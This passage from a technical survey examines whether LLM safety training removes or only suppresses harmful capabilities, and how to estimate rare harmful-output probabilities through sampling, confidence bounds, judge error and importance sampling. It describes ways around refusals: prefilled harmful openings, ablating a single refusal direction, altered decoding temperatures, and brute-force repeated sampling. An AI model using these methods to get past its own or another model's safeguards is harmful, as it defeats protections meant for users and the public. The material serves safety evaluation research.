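The explanation can still hold despite this gap between proof and measurement. Refusals are worded in many ways, so the pushes that different training examples give a token's score partly cancel. Averaged over the training data, the push equals how often the token occurs at that point minus the probability the model gives it. If the base model already predicts the right mixture of refusal wordings, the average push is zero even though no single word is certain.

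Because of autoregressive consistency, the base model tends to continue a harmful passage once it has begun. Lyu and colleagues found that this can happen even when the passage follows a long refusal. Protecting only the opening of a reply therefore isn't enough to prevent harmful answers.

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found that the divergence between the safety-trained and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 1.8 near the start of a reply to about 0.5 within the first 20 tokens. They also counted "base-favored tokens", which the base model gives a higher probability than the trained model does, and interpreted these as signs that safety training is incomplete.

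This second measure is weak evidence that harmful knowledge remains. Probabilities add up to 1, so any training that makes some tokens more likely makes others less likely, and those others count as base-favored. The most frequent base-favored tokens were line breaks, quotation marks and the end-of-text token, which are unrelated to harmful knowledge. For this count, the researchers also compared a Llama 3.1 base model with a trained model from the earlier Llama 3 release, so some of the difference may come from the version change.

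### Training that reaches deeper

If shallow training leaves the rest of a harmful answer intact, training that changes every position might remove it. Qi and colleagues tried one approach to this, training on texts that begin as a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal. This increased the model's divergence from the base model at later positions and made it more likely to refuse after starting a harmful answer.

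An experiment by Bach and colleagues shows that such a change in the output distribution can occur without removing a capability. They left the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alone and changed only the decoding, lowering the scores of tokens that the base model favoured more than the trained model did. The divergence from the base model rose to about 10 at the start of a reply and was still about 6 after 20 tokens. When the researchers supplied the first four tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued with harmful content in 0.2% of cases, down from 47.5%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 68.0% to 66.8%.

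The change was very deep by the usual measure, with a large divergence at every position. But the weights were unchanged, so the model could not have lost any stored knowledge. Such a divergence is therefore compatible with pure suppression.

Bach and colleagues then trained models to produce a similar effect without the special decoding. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rate at which the model continued a harmful answer fell from 23.0% to 0.5%, compared with 0.8% for the method of Qi and colleagues. This training changes the weights and might damage some knowledge, but the decoding experiment shows that the effect doesn't require such damage.

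Zhao and colleagues developed RePULSe to reduce bad completions that are too rare to sample. It trains a second model to produce low-scoring completions that the main model still gives some probability. The main model then learns from the ordinary reward on its own completions and from another signal that directly lowers the probability of the bad completions the second model found. As the main model improves, the second model keeps adapting to the failures that remain.

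In the two-token test, RePULSe reduced the total probability of bad completions far more than standard training did, with almost no difference in average reward. Zhao and colleagues also tried it on two small chat models, with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, using 20,000 prompts. It generally gave a better trade-off between average performance and the rate of very low-scoring completions. This advantage depended on training long enough to nearly converge, and the researchers leave open whether it would hold for much larger models.

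All of these outcomes are probabilities, and none measures how accurate the model is when it does answer. Directly lowering the probability of harmful text resembles some unlearning methods, so it might also remove knowledge, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test for this. If it only suppresses answers and makes them a thousand times rarer, a tester must draw a thousand times as many samples to collect enough answers to judge their quality.

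"Deeper" can also refer to a model's reasoning. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, using four rewards for replies to harmful requests. The rewards were for assessing the request's safety in the reasoning, keeping harmful content out of both the reasoning and the answer, keeping the two consistent, and offering useful safe advice in the answer. DeepSeek-R1, the largest model, improved from 38% to 73% on a benchmark of safe reasoning.

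To preserve general ability, Sun and colleagues removed the part of any safety-improving weight change that would have made reasoning worse. The largest model's MMLU score fell slightly, from 86.6% to 85.3%. MMLU doesn't measure whether harmful knowledge disappeared, and the study didn't test for that. Such knowledge may have remained, because the model was trained to explain why requests are dangerous and may need some of that knowledge to do so.

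### Toxic language in GPT-2

Studies of the network itself can show how training stops a model from producing certain text. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium, an early model with 24 layers. Each layer contains 4,096 neurons. Each neuron compares the hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text so far, with a stored list. Depending on how well the two match, the neuron adds a second stored list to the hidden state, which makes some words more likely and others less likely.

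The researchers first looked for units that promote toxic language. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise toxic comments from the model's hidden states, and it was right 94% of the time. The probe's weights give a direction in hidden-state space that corresponds to toxicity. The researchers picked the 128 units whose second lists pointed most closely in that direction, and found that many of them raised the probability of insults and swear words.

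Next, they used DPO to train the model to prefer non-toxic text, with 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights barely changed. Each set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its values before training, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The units that promoted toxic words were still there but less active, because small changes in earlier layers had shifted the hidden states that reached them. When the researchers made seven of these units respond more strongly, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, about the same as before training.

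The recovery is better evidence of suppression than the similarity of the weights. Tiny weight changes halved toxicity, so they might also be enough to erase a fact. But strengthening seven existing units taught the model no new words, so it must have kept the old ones. Using insults takes very little knowledge, though, and the experiment can't show what would happen to a long set of technical instructions.

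A later study, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, 2024), confirmed that the weights hardly change but corrected the explanation. The team examined GPT-2 medium and three newer models. In each original model, they set the activity of selected units to its level after DPO and left everything else unchanged. If DPO reduced toxicity mainly by quieting toxic units, this should have produced most of the reduction.

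It didn't. For each model, they adjusted the 256 units most closely aligned with toxicity:

| Model | Share of DPO's reduction in toxicity from the 256 units |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.5% |

Most of DPO's effect on toxicity came from small shifts spread over all the units. A little more than half of the units pushed the hidden state away from toxicity and the rest pushed it towards toxicity, so the overall reduction was the difference between the two. Yang and colleagues sorted the units that reduced toxicity into four groups, by whether they pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activity before training was positive or negative. Adjusting all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and about 85% to 95% as much as DPO did in Llama and Gemma.

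This makes the mechanism harder to locate, but training still suppressed the capability rather than removing it. The stored lists in all four models were almost identical before and after training.

### What changes when a model learns to refuse

Toxicity training changes how a model continues a text. Refusal also requires the model to distinguish between requests, since an instruction can be harmless or dangerous depending on what it is applied to. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) built an artificial language in which each input combined a task with some text to perform it on, and only certain combinations counted as unsafe. They trained small models to carry out the tasks, then used supervised fine-tuning, DPO or a simple form of unlearning to teach them to give an empty response to unsafe inputs.

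They then subtracted the weights before safety training from the weights after it, and found that the difference strongly affected unsafe inputs but had almost no effect on safe ones. It also pushed the network's activity in directions that the original weights had hardly used, so safe and unsafe inputs ended up in separate clusters. When the researchers increased the weight difference beyond what training had produced, models given supervised safety training became more resistant to jailbreaks and still performed well on safe inputs. They found similar patterns in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions.

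These results suggest that safety training adds a mechanism for handling unsafe requests and leaves most of the original network in place. Consistent with this, successful jailbreaks produced activity similar to that of safe inputs and largely didn't trigger the added mechanism. Unlearning explicitly lowered the probability of the unwanted outputs, but its weight change worked much like those of the other two methods, so an objective designed for forgetting can still produce something that works like a refusal. However, the tasks were artificial and the networks small, and the Llama experiments didn't measure how much dangerous knowledge remained.

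In full-sized chat models, a single direction in the network's activity controls much of whether the model refuses. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in each of 13 open models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. Activity along it differed between harmful and harmless requests. When they removed the direction, the models refused far fewer harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. Researchers can therefore vary how often a model answers, which can also help them build proposal models, the altered models used to help estimate very small probabilities.

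Removing a direction gives a model no new facts, so if the answers that follow are correct, the model must already have had the knowledge. But Arditi and colleagues judged harmfulness with a classifier that detects unsafe content and doesn't check whether instructions would work. Their experiment is therefore strong evidence about what controls refusal but weaker evidence about how much accurate knowledge the model retains after refusal training.

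*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether safety training occupies a separate part of the network, which developers could then protect during later training. The researchers identified the main directions in which safety training had changed the weights of five Llama and Qwen models, then trained the models further on either mathematics problems or harmful examples. They kept only the part of the new weight changes that lay along these directions. Compared with keeping an equally large part along random directions, this improved mathematics more after the mathematics training and increased harmfulness more after the harmful training. The directions therefore did not appear to be specific to safety.

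They also trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, and removed the part of the weight change along the safety directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematical ability, and it fell faster than when they removed random directions. Any training seemed to have a large effect along the safety directions. Harmful and harmless prompts also produced overlapping activity in the network.

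This finding is compatible with a single refusal direction because the two studies tested different things. Arditi and colleagues asked whether changing one direction is enough to control refusal, while Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether any set of directions handles only safety. One direction can switch refusal on or off even though the ability to recognise a harmful request depends on much of the network. A developer therefore can't find and inspect a separate safety component to establish that a harmful capability was removed, and has to measure the answers that the whole model can still produce.

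## Estimating the harm probability by repeated sampling

The most direct way to measure how often a model answers a prompt harmfully is to sample many completions and count the harmful ones. The harmful fraction estimates the harm probability, which is the chance that one completion sampled for that prompt under stated decoding settings counts as harmful. It equals the sum of the probabilities of all completions that the judge (the classifier or model that assesses them) would label harmful. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) defines the same total for completions up to a fixed length, and points out that two models can refuse the same prompt in similar ways and still have very different totals.

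Nobody can calculate this sum exactly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens allow about 10^4,699 possible completions. Monte Carlo estimation approximates the sum using a manageable number of randomly sampled completions.

### The procedure

For a single prompt, the tester takes four steps:

1. Fix the prompt, the decoding settings, the length limit, the judge and the number of completions, n.
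2. Draw n completions, each in a new conversation and with fresh randomness.
3. Run the judge on every completion and count the harmful ones, k.
4. Report k/n together with a confidence interval.

If the harm probability p is small, the estimate k/n is typically off by about 1/√(np) of the true value. Suppose, as before, that a lasagne recipe stands in for harmful output, and that the model writes one in every 1,000 completions. A run of 10,000 completions will yield about ten recipes, with a typical error of 32%. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 recipes, which requires about 100,000 completions.

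The tester has to choose n in advance, because stopping at the first recipe, after N attempts, and reporting a rate of 1/N overestimates the true rate on average. With a true rate of 0.001, such reports would average about 0.007, because a few early recipes produce very large values. The number of attempts is still a sensible measure of a prompt's risk, since its average is 1/p, and *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) uses it that way.

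The completions must also be independent. If a service returns stored replies to repeated requests, 10,000 requests can yield far fewer independent samples.

### What a count can establish

The probability of harm can be above zero even when the estimate is zero, so when harm is rare, the confidence interval matters more than the estimate. The standard interval, k/n plus or minus about two standard errors, fails when k = 0 because its width is then zero.

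The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this problem. For 95% confidence, its two ends solve

P(k or more harmful completions in n, if p = lower end) = 0.025

P(k or fewer harmful completions in n, if p = upper end) = 0.025

The lower end of the interval is a rate so small that a count as high as the observed one would be surprising, and the upper end is a rate so large that a count as low as the observed one would be. The probabilities of these counts come from the binomial distribution, in which exactly j harmful completions have probability C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j completions out of n. When k = 0, the lower end is zero. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value of p at least 95% of the time, however small p is.

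Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply this interval to the harm probability of a single prompt, and Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2025) use the same bound to test unlearning. Here is what it gives for 10,000 completions:

| Recipes found | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 3.7 × 10^-4 |
| 1 | 10^-4 | 2.5 × 10^-6 to 5.6 × 10^-4 |
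| 3 | 3 × 10^-4 | 6.2 × 10^-5 to 8.8 × 10^-4 |
| 10 | 10^-3 | 4.8 × 10^-4 to 1.8 × 10^-3 |
| 100 | 10^-2 | 8.1 × 10^-3 to 1.2 × 10^-2 |

If the samples contain only one harmful recipe, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 200 times the lower end. With ten recipes, the upper end is still almost four times the lower end.

A tester who finds no recipes usually wants only an upper limit, and can then put the whole 5% on that side. The limit is the rate at which n completions in a row would all be harmless 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the solution is close to

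p = 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 completions, it gives an upper bound of 3 × 10^-4. Drug regulators rely on the same rule, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If a side effect never occurs among 3,000 patients in a trial, its true rate could be as high as one in 1,000.

The same arithmetic gives the chance of seeing a rare event at all, which is 1 − (1 − p)^n:

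| Harm probability | Chance of at least one harmful completion in 10,000 | Completions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 99.995% | 3,000 |
| 10^-4 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 10^-5 | 9.5% | 300,000 |
| 10^-6 | 1% | 3 million |

A model that writes a recipe once in 10,000 completions on average will produce none in a test of 10,000 completions more than a third of the time.

A clean result also does little to distinguish one small rate from another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a benchmark of 520 trials with no harmful output. The probability of that result is 59% if the true rate is 0.001 and 77% if it is 0.0005, so it is only slightly better evidence for the lower rate. If the true rate were 0.01, a clean result would be quite surprising, and more informative than a single harmful output.

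Kaur treats whether a model can produce an output at all as a separate question. A capable model that rarely shows the capability will usually produce a clean result, as an incapable model would, but an incapable model would almost never produce the output. A single recipe that matches the restaurant's printed version on nine of its ten choices is therefore far stronger evidence about the model's capability than 9,999 refusals, provided that the match is real.

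### Ten thousand completions for each request

In the largest part of their brute-force experiment, Angell and colleagues sent each of the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark 10,000 times to each of five safety-trained models. They used temperature 1 and no jailbreak, and collected 15.65 million completions. They also generated one completion per request with greedy decoding. To judge the completions, they used StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge, a small model that gives scores in steps of 0.25, and set the threshold for harm at 0.75.

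| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy completion | Requests with at least one harmful completion in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to five of the 313 requests. With repeated sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to about 230 of them. Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models by either measure, went from one request to 56.

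The two columns differ in decoding method as well as number of completions, so repeated sampling may not explain the whole gap. But the share of requests with at least one harmful completion rose steadily as Angell and colleagues drew more samples at the same temperature. For many requests, then, the judge labels only one completion in hundreds or thousands as harmful.

The right-hand column shows the share of requests the model answered at least once in 10,000 tries, not the probability of harm on each try. Llama's 74.0% therefore includes requests it answered once as well as requests it answered 5,000 times. The remaining 26% may not be safe either, since the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 × 10^-4 on the harm probability for each of those requests.

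If a tester calculates a 95% interval for each of 313 requests, as many as 16 of the intervals can be expected to miss the true value by chance. A tester who wants to single out the worst requests should therefore draw new completions for those requests and estimate their rates again.

### Why the ranking of models can change

Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when they drew few samples per request, but to more requests after about 1,000 samples each. The ranking can reverse like this when one model fails often on a few requests and the other fails rarely on each of many.

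Take two invented models and 100 requests. Model C has a harm probability of 1% on 30 requests and practically zero on the rest. Model D has a harm probability of 0.05% on 80 requests and practically zero on the rest. The expected number of requests with at least one harmful completion is:

| Completions per request | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 19.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 30.0 | 31.5 |
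| 10,000 | 30.0 | 79.5 |

Model D looks much safer than model C at 100 completions per request and much worse at 10,000. If users sent each request equally often, model C would give 7.5 times as many harmful answers, because its average harm probability is 0.3% and model D's is 0.04%. But someone who repeated each request thousands of times could get harmful answers to far more of the requests from model D than from model C.

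A single count of affected requests can't convey both facts. It is more informative to report the harm probability for every request, or at least the average and the number of requests above several thresholds.

### How decoding settings change the result

Suppose a model has only two ways to begin its reply to the lasagne request: a refusal with probability 0.999 and a recipe with probability 0.001. Changing the temperature to τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales them so that they add up to 1. At temperature 0.5, the recipe's probability becomes

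0.001² / (0.999² + 0.001²) ≈ 10^-6

and at temperature 2, with square roots in place of squares, it becomes about 3%. The weights are identical in every row of this table:

| Decoding | Probability of the recipe opening | Completions for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 1.0 × 10^-6 | 3 million |
| Temperature 0.7 | 5.2 × 10^-5 | 58,000 |
| Temperature 1 | 10^-3 | 3,000 |
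| Temperature 2 | 3.1 × 10^-2 | 97 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 0 | No number is enough |
| Greedy | 0 | No number is enough |

Top-p sampling at 0.95 excludes the recipe opening, so a tester who used that setting could draw a billion completions, find no recipes and calculate a very low upper limit on the harm probability. The limit would be correct for that setting but would not show whether the model had lost the recipe.

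Huang, Gupta and colleagues showed in 2023 that changing only the decoding settings could lead models to answer harmful requests. In a more recent example from Nazeri and colleagues, the same model and prompt produced no harmful samples at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.

They also calculated lower bounds on the harm probability by searching for harmful completions and adding up their exact probabilities. For one prompt to Llama 3.2 3B, the bound rose from about 4 × 10^-19 at temperature 0.2 to 4 × 10^-7 at temperature 1. The true probabilities could be higher, since the search found only some of the harmful completions. A completion counted as harmful here if it contained any term from a short list, so these figures don't measure how often the model gave a usable answer.

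A higher temperature doesn't always produce more harmful answers. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts, using four temperatures and five random seeds. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of prompts whose label changed between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. But the share of completions that fully complied was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that the higher temperature may have made some answers too incoherent to count.

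Another possible explanation is that raising the temperature makes improbable openings more likely and probable ones less likely. If a model starts to comply with probability 0.9 at temperature 1, it will do so with probability 0.75 at temperature 2. Most of the harmful completions in an average come from prompts the model usually answers, so the average can fall even while rare answers become more common on all the other prompts.

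Larsen's results at temperature 0 also show that greedy decoding, which is deterministic in theory, can vary in practice. Depending on the model, between 5% and 12% of prompts received different labels across five runs that should have been identical. Differences in the order of a GPU's arithmetic can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks, and some of the label changes came from the judge.

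Larsen recommends up to ten samples per prompt. That is enough to find out what a model usually does, but it will miss a one-in-1,000 event about 99% of the time.

To estimate how often users will see harmful text, the tester should copy the deployed service's sampling settings. For finding out whether a capability survived training, temperature 1 with the full softmax is better, because it uses the probabilities the model computes and excludes no tokens. Temperatures well above 1 make refusals less likely, but they also make errors more likely at every later token, so a garbled recipe at temperature 2 is weak evidence that the model has forgotten the recipe.

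### False alarms when harm is rare

So far the calculations have assumed that the judge is always right. Its errors matter more as harm becomes rarer, and the two kinds of error have very different effects. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, worked out the consequences for Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of posts to estimate how often users see forbidden content. The measured rate is

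measured rate = r × p + f × (1 − p)

where p is the true rate, r is the share of harmful items that the judge catches, and f is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that it flags.

If the true rate and the false-positive rate are both 0.1%, about half of the flagged completions are harmless. If the true rate falls to 0.001% and the false-positive rate stays at 0.1%, a million completions will contain about 10 harmful ones and produce about 1,000 false alarms, so the measured rate will be about a hundred times too high.

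Missed cases distort the estimate less, as long as the tester knows roughly what share the judge misses. A judge that catches 90% of harmful completions makes the rate look 10% too low. If it catches only a fifth, a run of 10,000 completions with none flagged gives an upper limit of 1.5 × 10^-3, instead of the 3 × 10^-4 a perfect judge would give. If nobody knows what share the judge catches, such a run gives no upper limit. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reaches this conclusion from a study of automated customer transactions, in which a judge reported no defects but was known to miss most of them.

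False alarms by the judge could in principle account for much of Angell and colleagues' result. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 7,400 harmless completions, 74% of requests would have at least one false alarm in 10,000 completions, even if Llama-3.1-8B answered none of the requests. The result for Olmo-3-7B makes this explanation less likely. Only 17.9% of its requests had any flagged completion, so the judge's false-alarm rate on Olmo's replies can't be much above one in 50,000, assuming the rate is similar across requests. For false alarms to explain Llama's result, the judge would have to be about seven times as likely to flag a harmless reply from Llama as one from Olmo. That is possible, since the two models may word their refusals differently, and only a check of the flagged completions could rule it out.

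### How accurate current judges are

A judge can agree with people on most responses and still flag a substantial share of safe ones as harmful. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a majority vote of five judges matched the majority of three human annotators on 92.2% of 500 responses. In *SARSteer* (2025), a single judge agreed with people on 90.8% of another 500, but it flagged 43 of the 314 responses that people considered safe, a false-positive rate of almost 14%. It missed only three of the 186 unsafe ones.

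A false-positive rate of 14% can't apply to plain refusals, or every request in the experiment by Angell and colleagues would have had over a thousand flagged completions. The rate depends on what the harmless completions look like, because a harmless discussion of a dangerous subject is much harder to classify than a short apology. *SARSteer* found that its judge was influenced by the topic of a response even when the content was safe. A tester therefore needs the judge's error rate on the kind of completions the tested model produces, and overall agreement on a mixed sample is a poor substitute.

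*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the most relevant evidence because it used the same StrongREJECT judge at effectively the same threshold. The researchers put 100 harmful requests to four open models, both directly and with several kinds of jailbreak, and collected 6,642 completions that the judge had flagged. People labelled all of them and considered 5,205 (78%) harmless.

That proportion may not carry over to unaltered requests. Many of the completions came from jailbreaks that produce distorted text, and one method tried each request up to 10,000 times, which gives false alarms many chances to occur. However, the human labelers counted a completion as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its facts were wrong, so their labels can overstate what the model knows.

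The judge's instructions are lenient too. A score of 0.75 corresponds to a grade of 4 out of 5, which the instructions describe as partial help that may be vague or incorrect.

The judge's accuracy also varies with the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models are better at recognising explicit harm such as violence than at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. If a model's measured harm probability differs between two subjects, the difference may therefore come from the judge.

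### Checking the flagged completions

The simplest remedy is for people to read every flagged completion. This takes little work when harm is rare. With a true rate of 10^-5 and a false-positive rate of 10^-3, a run of 10,000 completions yields about ten to read. The tester then computes the Clopper–Pearson interval from the confirmed cases only. To find out how many harmful completions the judge misses, the tester can give it some that are already known to be harmful, in this example correct lasagne recipes with varied wording. Reading random unflagged completions would be far less efficient, since almost all of them would be refusals.

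If there are too many flagged completions to read, a second judge can screen them, but its errors are far from independent of the first judge's. If they were independent, and each judge wrongly flagged one harmless completion in 1,000, both would wrongly flag only one in a million, which would be low enough to measure even a true rate of 10^-5. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four other judges on the kind of completions a second judge would screen, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged. On average, the four did little better than chance. Three of them had accuracies between 17% and 30% on cases that all the other judges got wrong, so agreement among judges is weak evidence that they are right.

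The same study recommends collecting several flagged completions for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged completions are truly harmful, a single flagged completion has a 22% chance of being harmful, while the chance that at least one of ten is harmful would be 92% if the judge's errors were independent. But a judge may make the same mistake on ten similar refusals, so all ten flags on one request could be false.

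Testers can also correct the measured rate with a formula that reverses the one above:

p = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a version of this correction, with both error rates estimated from a set of completions that people have labelled. The correction works well for common events but badly for rare ones. Suppose the judge flags 12 of 10,000 completions, catches 90% of real cases, and raises two false alarms on 2,000 harmless examples. The corrected rate is 2.2 × 10^-4. But two false alarms in 2,000 are compatible with a false-positive rate from 1.2 × 10^-4 to 3.6 × 10^-3, so the true harm probability could be between zero and about 1.2 × 10^-3. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 10^-5, the judge would have to raise no false alarms on 300,000 completions that people had labelled harmless.

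A comparison model provides a check that needs no human labels. The tester runs it on the same prompts, with the same settings and the same judge. Suppose the judge flags 12 of 10,000 completions from the tested model and 9 of 10,000 from the comparison model. If the two models had equal rates, the tested model would receive at least 12 of the 21 flags 33% of the time, so its 12 flags are no evidence that it kept the restaurant's recipe. The comparison is fair only if the two models word their refusals similarly, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy varied considerably between models. This is another reason to give both models the same refusal training.

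By reading the flagged completions, the tester can also measure accuracy given an answer. Suppose five of the 12 flagged completions are refusals that mention ingredients and seven are recipes, six of which match the printed recipe on at least nine of its ten choices. The accuracy is then 86%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 99.6%. If only 5% of the comparison model's recipes match that well, the tested model clearly kept much of what it knew, even though it answered fewer than one request in 1,000. Seven recipes are too few to show that its accuracy is as high as it was before training. The 86% figure may also be too high, because a judge that rewards specific detail could miss vague and incorrect recipes. The tester can avoid this by marking every completion that attempts an answer against the answer key, whatever the judge's score.

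## Estimating probabilities too small to sample directly

If a model writes a lasagne recipe once in ten million completions, a tester would need about 100 million completions to collect ten recipes. A tester who can run the model's weights can instead compute the exact probability the model assigns to any given text, including text it would almost never write.

### The probability of one known text

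To calculate the probability of a known text, the tester gives the model the prompt followed by the text and multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to the text's tokens. This takes one pass through the network and no sampling.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, used this method to study how easily models reproduce passages from their training data. They gave a model the first 50 tokens of a passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with the next 50 word for word. From that probability, one can calculate the chance of seeing the passage at least once in any number of tries. They also had Pythia 6.9B, an open research model, generate 1,000 completions for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched the calculated probabilities.

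Calculating a passage's exact probability can reveal memorised text that greedy decoding misses. Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of 10,000 emails from its training data under greedy decoding, but with top-k sampling (k = 40) it could reproduce up to 9.04% of them given enough tries. In one example from a larger Pythia model, greedy decoding matched the original for 36 tokens, then diverged because the correct next token was only the second most probable. Sampling would still reproduce the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

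A model might also produce a passage by luck, so Hayes and colleagues repeated the calculation with 10,000 emails that the model had never seen. Even with a very large number of tries, fewer than 1% of these emails had a 10% chance of appearing, compared with more than 5% of the training emails. (The unseen emails came from a spam collection, so differences in style may explain part of the gap.)

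To test for removal, a tester can compare the probability a model gives a text with the probability given by a model trained without that text. Suppose the tested model gives a restaurant's printed lasagne recipe a probability of 10^-12, and a model trained without the recipe gives it 10^-60. Neither model would ever write the recipe in practice, but the tested model has clearly retained information about it. The tester can also largely exclude the effect of refusal by scoring only the part of the recipe after its opening words.

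### Why this is only a lower bound

The exact score covers only one wording, so it underestimates the harm probability, which covers all of them. In the earlier example, where a model wrote a recipe about once in 1,000 tries, scoring only one wording would underestimate the total by a factor of more than a billion.

Even small variations in wording can add substantially to the probability that a model produces a given text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, scored a passage from *The Great Gatsby* with an early Llama model. The exact wording had a probability of 14.3%, and adding two nearly identical versions raised the total to 35.8%. Scoring every such version is infeasible, because a 50-token passage has more than 10^12 variants that differ in at most two tokens.

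Cooper and colleagues instead used beam search, which builds many texts in parallel and keeps only the most probable ones, typically 20, at each step. Adding up the probabilities of the finished texts close enough to the original gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of generating such a text, and takes about as much compute as 20 ordinary samples. For one *Gatsby* passage, the bound was about 0.01, or 89% of the estimate from 10,000 samples. This works well for memorised text because a few wordings account for most of the probability. A recipe the model composes from scratch could be worded in an enormous number of ways, so the few most probable wordings may account for almost none of the total probability.

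Searching for a sufficiently probable harmful completion can prove that one exists, but it has a similar limit, because a failed search may have missed one. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, call this task the "jailbreak oracle problem". The problem is to determine, for a given model, prompt, decoding method and judge, whether any completion that the judge counts as harmful has a probability above a chosen threshold. The threshold depends on length because longer texts are generally less probable.

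Even if no single harmful completion reaches a probability threshold of 10^-9, the total probability of harmful completions can be much higher. For example, a billion different recipes with a probability of 10^-12 each add up to 10^-3. Estimating the total requires a method that samples from all the harmful completions and accounts for how rare they are.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws completions from a proposal model that produces the rare event often, then corrects for the difference between that model and the target, which is the model under test.

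Let P(y) be the probability of completion y under the target and Q(y) its probability under the proposal. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge counts the completion as harmful and 0 otherwise. The harm probability is

p = Σ P(y) × h(y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ Q(y) × [ P(y) / Q(y) ] × h(y)

This is the average, over completions drawn from the proposal, of h(y) times the ratio P(y)/Q(y). The ratio is the completion's weight, w(y). With n draws, the estimate is

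estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(yᵢ) × h(yᵢ)

If a recipe is 5,000 times as probable under the proposal model as under the target model, the tester gives each appearance of it a weight of 1/5,000. The tester can calculate every weight because both models give an exact probability for any text.

The estimate is unbiased (correct on average over many repetitions) as long as the proposal can produce every harmful completion that the target can. Sampling from the proposal's full softmax guarantees this, but top-k or top-p sampling could exclude some of those completions.

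The best possible proposal would produce only harmful completions, in the same proportions as the target:

Q*(y) = P(y) × h(y) / p

Every weight would then equal p, so a single draw would give the exact answer. But building this proposal requires knowing p. Generating its completions token by token would also require knowing the chance that each partial text will end up harmful. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that this chance is p itself before the first token. Practical methods therefore use approximations of the ideal proposal.

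### A worked example

Suppose the target tries to answer the lasagne request with probability 10^-4, and 60% of its answers are usable recipes, which stand in for harmful completions. The true probability of a harmful completion is therefore 6 × 10^-5. The proposal answers half the time, and its answers have the same distribution as the target's.

Every answer then has the same weight, 10^-4 / 0.5, or 2 × 10^-4. Of 500 draws, about 250 will be answers and about 150 of those will be usable recipes. The estimate is

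150 × (2 × 10^-4) / 500 = 6 × 10^-5

The estimate varies only with how many of the 500 draws are usable recipes, so its relative error is about 7%. Plain sampling would need about 3.6 million completions to be as accurate.

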